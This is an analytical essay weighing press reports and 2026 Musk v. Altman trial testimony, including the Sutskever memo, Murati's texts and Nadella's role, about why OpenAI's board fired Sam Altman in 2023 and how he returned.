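According to thezvi, any responsible board would have removed Altman given these facts. He had already reached that conclusion in 2023, so his agreement with Hagey provides little independent confirmation. However, he also counted five members as loyal to Altman, even without Sutskever, when the board had nine members. Altman could have used that majority to appoint more allies, but he let three of these allies leave without replacing them. thezvi considered this epic incompetence. It is also what one would expect if Altman was not trying to control the board at that stage, which is a reason for caution about treating the later quarrel over seats as part of a long-laid plan.

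He also objected to the excerpt's opening scene, in which the investor Peter Thiel warns Altman over dinner that effective altruists have taken over OpenAI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. He said the scene had nothing to do with the firing and would lead readers to blame it on "the safety people". Much the same objection applies to the article's opening theme.

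### How Altman came back

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, also published in 2025, covers more than the board crisis. Hao had reported on AI since 2018 and was one of the few journalists to gain access to OpenAI. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao interviewed the company's leaders and scientists, and entry-level workers around the world. Such sources are well placed to describe how OpenAI works and whom its products affect, but most would have known about the directors' private deliberations only at second hand.

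Farrow praised both Hagey and Hao but thought the public still lacked a definitive account of the evidence against Altman. He and Marantz spent about eighteen months trying to provide one. They talked to more than a hundred people, and to Altman more than a dozen times, and obtained internal documents, including the Sutskever memo. The New Yorker published their article of some 17,000 words in April 2026.

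The two reporters did not find a single decisive offence. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview with both of them, Marantz described "a small accumulation" of detailed patterns of behaviour that had convinced people like Sutskever that Altman could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. This agrees with what people close to the board had told Time in December 2023, and it weakens the article's impression that the McCauley calls were the trigger.

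The New Yorker article also leaves much to the reader's judgement. Some of its examples are serious, such as allegations that Altman deceived directors and executives about safety-testing requirements. Others are trivial, such as colleagues' recollection that he claimed to be a champion table tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said this had probably been a joke. Some of the sources, including board members, called him a pathological liar. That accusation carries some weight when many people who have worked with someone make it, but it can't establish what Altman said to a particular director in October 2023.

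Farrow also mentioned a message to the board from Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, warning that the company was going off the rails on its safety mission. The message fits the article's account of alarm about AI better than most of what the former directors have said. It shows that such alarm reached the board, but not that it decided anyone's vote.

The New Yorker added most on Altman's return. The Times article had left it uncertain whether Altman led the campaign or his friends had to talk him into it. Farrow describes Altman "clawing his way back", in part by telling investors that the board had fired him over something insubstantial. In this account Altman is much more active than the puzzled man in parts of the Times article, though he could still have hesitated in the first few hours.

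Several of those investors later told Farrow that they had acted on very partial information and would have had more concerns if they had known the full claims. One prominent backer said people had given Altman the benefit of the doubt at the time, but he had not changed enough since. Other investors still support him. Such regrets are easier to voice once the investment has paid off, and they don't show that the investors would have acted differently in 2023, when their money was at risk.

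The old board had helped keep people ignorant of why it fired Altman. Farrow said some of the directors now acknowledge that they received bad legal advice. Nadella couldn't get an explanation, so he called the former director Reid Hoffman, who asked around and couldn't find one either. So people looked for the usual reasons for a sudden dismissal, such as embezzlement or a sex crime, and when they found none, they concluded that there was no good reason. One former board member described the directors who fired Altman as "very JV" (junior varsity, a school's second-string team).

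When Farrow put the criticism of his honesty to him, Altman attributed the behaviour to a wish to please people and an aversion to conflict. He said this had caused problems, particularly earlier in his career, but that he had at least partly moved past it. He thereby conceded that people had reason to complain but disputed the motive they saw. A wish to please and avoid conflict could plausibly lead someone to promise two researchers the same role without scheming. Altman also argued that his ability to unite different groups had helped OpenAI grow.

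Farrow thought the piece was fair to Altman, even generous. There is some support for this, since he and Marantz did not endorse the lurid allegations about Altman's private life that Altman's rivals, including intermediaries for Musk, had been circulating. The two reporters spent months investigating the allegations and found no evidence for them.

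## What sworn testimony and court exhibits show

The Sutskever memo, which Farrow and Marantz had obtained for the New Yorker, also became an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*. Lawyers questioned Sutskever about it in a deposition on 1 October 2025. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, elicited testimony about the charges against Altman, and Sutskever's answers to Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, showed that he had done little to check them.

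### The Sutskever memo

The first page accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever confirmed that this had been his view. When Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination."

Sutskever wrote the memo because the independent directors wanted one. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots. Toner said in her deposition that Sutskever had come to her a little earlier with serious concerns about Altman, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). The two accounts are consistent if Sutskever raised the matter and the directors then asked him for evidence. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared it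 would leak. If Altman had learned of the discussions, Sutskever said, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

The New Yorker reported about 70 pages, not 52. Sutskever testified that he had also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman. The larger figure may cover both documents, but that is a guess.

His testimony also helps settle whether he had been whispering with the independent directors for months, a point on which the Times's two stories disagreed. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He wouldn't call it planning, because it wasn't feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. He also said that he had had little contact with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before he raised the subject with Toner. But he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent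 a year gathering proof* (2026). So if anyone was whispering for months, it was probably Sutskever and Murati. (The headline's year of gathering proof goes further than the deposition, in which Sutskever spent a year considering the idea and collected the screenshots when the directors asked for them.)

Sutskever thought Toner's paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate". He talked to Altman about asking her to leave the board and, "at least at one point", expressed support for it. This seems odd because he needed Toner's vote to remove Altman, but if she had left, he, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have been a majority of the five remaining directors. He could have wanted both Toner and Altman gone, or he could have been humouring Altman.

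Eddy weakened the memo most by asking, about one claim after another, whether Sutskever had spoken to the people involved, which he had not. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. According to the memo, Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Murati was also his only source for a claim that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. He never asked Brockman either, because "it didn't occur to me". The memo listed several employees whom the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever couldn't recall any discussion of interviewing them.

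He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His testimony supports WilmerHale's criticism that the directors hurried and made no full inquiry, even though he was the one who most wanted Altman out.

The memo and Murati's complaints are therefore mostly one source. That doesn't make the charges false, and when Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no. Some of the memo is better supported, since Sutskever knew firsthand that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". This supports Hagey's account of their quarrel over who would direct research.

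The directors also had grievances that did not come from Murati. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, testified that the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch of that size happening without any communication with the board, Robertson and colleagues reported from the courtroom. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she is close to Musk and his lawyers represented her, but her sworn testimony confirms Toner's best-known example.

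### GPT-4 Turbo and the deployment safety board

One section of the memo is titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". "Jason" is Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and the DSB is the deployment safety board. Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

Murati did know. In video testimony that the jury saw in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the new model did not need to go before the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "No". According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she had checked with Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's. As a precaution, she then had the model go through the board anyway. (Big Technology's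 *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* confirms that the model was GPT-4 Turbo.)

This allegation is much stronger than most in circulation because it involves a specific statement, a named person who could contradict it, and a witness under oath. The best-supported part is that Altman and Kwon gave Murati different answers. Altman could have misunderstood Kwon, or heard what he wanted to hear from a lawyer who was hedging. Murati, who knew both men well, thought Altman was lying, but that is her judgement of his intent.

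Musk's side presented the episode as more serious than Murati's evidence supports. Molo asked David Schizer, the Columbia law professor, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model proves safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. But according to Murati, the review took place. The alleged false statement would still matter a great deal to directors who relied on such reviews, since the review happened only because Murati didn't take Altman at his word.

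### Murati's part in the firing and the return

In the article, Murati is close to a bystander who "didn't have answers" when Nadella phoned her. The Times corrected this picture in March 2024, when it reported that she had taken complaints about Altman to both him and the board, and the trial exhibits add further detail about her role.

Murati's complaints began more than a year before the crisis. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman, she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, that priorities kept shifting, and that she was learning of his concerns from other people when he should have come to her. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes the document at length. Murati testified that she stood by these criticisms and that they were "completely management related".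 This counts against the Times article's account of a clash between fear and profit, because Murati supplied most of the evidence against Altman and her complaints were mainly about how he managed.

It may be true, in a narrow sense, that Murati had no answers for Nadella. Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo but couldn't definitely remember doing so, and she may not have known which of her complaints the directors had acted on. But she must have had a better idea of the directors' reasons than almost anyone outside the board. By the early hours of Monday she certainly did, because she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you".

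That message was one of 78 she and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. Altman asked whether things were going in a good or bad direction. "Directionally very bad," she replied. She told him the board was about to appoint a "rando twitch guy" (Shear) and that she hoped Nadella could help undo it. As interim chief executive, she had already rehired Altman, and D'Angelo knew about it.

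Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi". This is some of the best evidence for the article's theme of fear, because she wrote it privately during the crisis. However, she was paraphrasing the directors in the middle of the night, and writing to Altman while trying to bring him back. In another text, Altman offered to "just walk away if that helps". On the same night he told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected a board arrangement D'Angelo was working on. Altman appears to have been both fighting and hesitating, which would explain why the article's description of him had seemed inconsistent.

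Murati's signature was first on the employee letter, which complained, among other things, that the board had replaced her. That Monday she texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that the board seemed close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed "our petition".

Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive". She said Murati was waiting to see how others would react and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati also seemed uninterested, Toner said, in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision.

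Murati's explanation was that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. There is nothing contradictory in this. An executive can complain about her boss for a year and still be appalled when the board fires him without warning and can't say why. It doesn't explain why she kept quiet about her own part, though. Employees who saw her name at the top of the letter presumably took her for a colleague as baffled as they were. Had they known that she had supplied much of the case against Altman, some of them might have asked her about it before signing. (Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, as Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence.)

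### The call with Anthropic

Over the same weekend, the board talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was on the call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. He testified that they were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks lasted "extremely briefly". He was very unhappy about the proposal, but said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and recalled Toner as the most supportive.

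Toner publicly denied this after the transcript came out. In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and that she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection of how much the other directors supported the idea. Sutskever had testified that he didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He gave his account under oath, unlike Toner, but he was describing other people's attitudes on a call two years earlier.

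The merger talks with Anthropic took place after Altman's firing, when OpenAI was at risk of collapse, so they are weak evidence that the directors fired him in order to hand the company to a rival. OpenAI's lawyer seemed to suggest that motive when she followed her questions about Toner's paper, which had praised Anthropic, with questions about the merger.

### Why Sutskever changed sides

The article leaves the impression that Anna Brockman's tears moved Sutskever to sign the employee letter. At the trial, on 11 May 2026, he said instead that he signed because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026; Piedmont Exedra, 2026). He called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last throw in American football (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). He had badly misjudged how the staff would react. In his deposition he rejected Hagey's claim that he had expected employees to cheer,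 but said he hadn't expected them to "feel strongly either way". He then avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first that Microsoft was preparing to hire them.

Money is the obvious alternative explanation. Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. He testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend, and his lawyer stopped him from saying how much it was worth then. His account of his state of mind cannot be checked. The stake also makes his criticism of Altman more credible, since he had little to gain from telling a jury that the company's chief executive lies.

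Sutskever's regret did not extend to the charges themselves. He told the jury, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, that an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" does not help anyone "reach any grand goal", and he blamed his fellow directors for haste, inexperience and taking bad legal advice. His public apology in November 2023 was closer to an admission that the firing had failed, though readers at the time could easily have taken it for a retraction.

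### Nadella's account

Nadella testified the same day that he had known nothing about the firing beforehand and "never got clarity" on the alleged lack of candour, which matches the article's account of his calls. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he described the firing as "amateur city, as far as I was concerned" and thought "jealousies" might have been involved.

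Nadella was more involved than this suggests. He denied demanding Altman's return but acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). That is more than twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. He and his colleagues also discussed 14 possible directors for the board if Altman returned. WIRED reports that they vetoed at least two and that one of the 14 later joined. Nadella described all of this as making suggestions. The Times article had mentioned his part in interviewing Summers, but the list of 14 names makes Microsoft's influence over the new board look considerably larger, and supports the article's conclusion about corporate power more strongly than its own reporting did.

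### Altman's answer

Altman testified on 12 May that the board had not fired him for lying, and he attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" and called the firing an "incredible betrayal", according to California Insider. Quartz (2026) reports that the directors had told him little except that he had been less than forthcoming.

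Altman's criticism of the process is reasonable. Nobody showed him the memo or asked for his side before the vote, which made it hard for him to rebut the pattern of behavior it alleged. Some of the memo's claims had also passed through two people before they reached Sutskever.

In May 2026, Molo put it to Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree with it. "Misunderstandings" is a plausible explanation for any one of the incidents, but it becomes less plausible as more people independently misunderstand him. However, much of the memo came from Murati, so there are fewer independent complaints than there appear to be.

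Altman said he had been angry and hurt and at first did not want to return to OpenAI. He then decided to go back to what he called "the burning building", provided that the old board left and that the new one was stable and "would work with me". This matches the article's later passages, which portray him as reluctant. But McCauley testified in her deposition that after the firing she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." Her account is secondhand, but if the reports were accurate, Altman was rallying staff, whatever he felt about returning.

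She was a better witness to the directors' own reasons. She described "repeated crisis events" arising from Altman's behaviour and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She also said the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". People close to the board had drawn the same link between candour and safety when they spoke to Time in 2023.

### What the court decided

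Musk sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, alleging that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. The firing was relevant mainly because it might help jurors judge Altman's honesty. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers as saying that the case, like many others, would depend on whom the jury believed. Musk's lawyers therefore had good reason to emphasize accusations that Altman had lied, and OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to portray the board as careless. Neither side was investigating the events of November 2023 for their own sake.

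The public record has large gaps. Jurors saw Murati, Toner and McCauley only in video depositions, and McCauley's came in segments. The released transcript of Sutskever's deposition skips more than a hundred pages at one point and breaks off just after Molo asks why the board agreed to resign and reinstate Altman. The courtroom quotations are also approximate. When Molo asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I think so" according to The Mendocino Voice and "I believe so" according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

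KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the trial ended on 18 May 2026 with a verdict for Altman's side. The court dismissed Musk's case because he had filed his claims too late. It made no finding on whether Altman had misled the board or whether the directors had been right to fire him.
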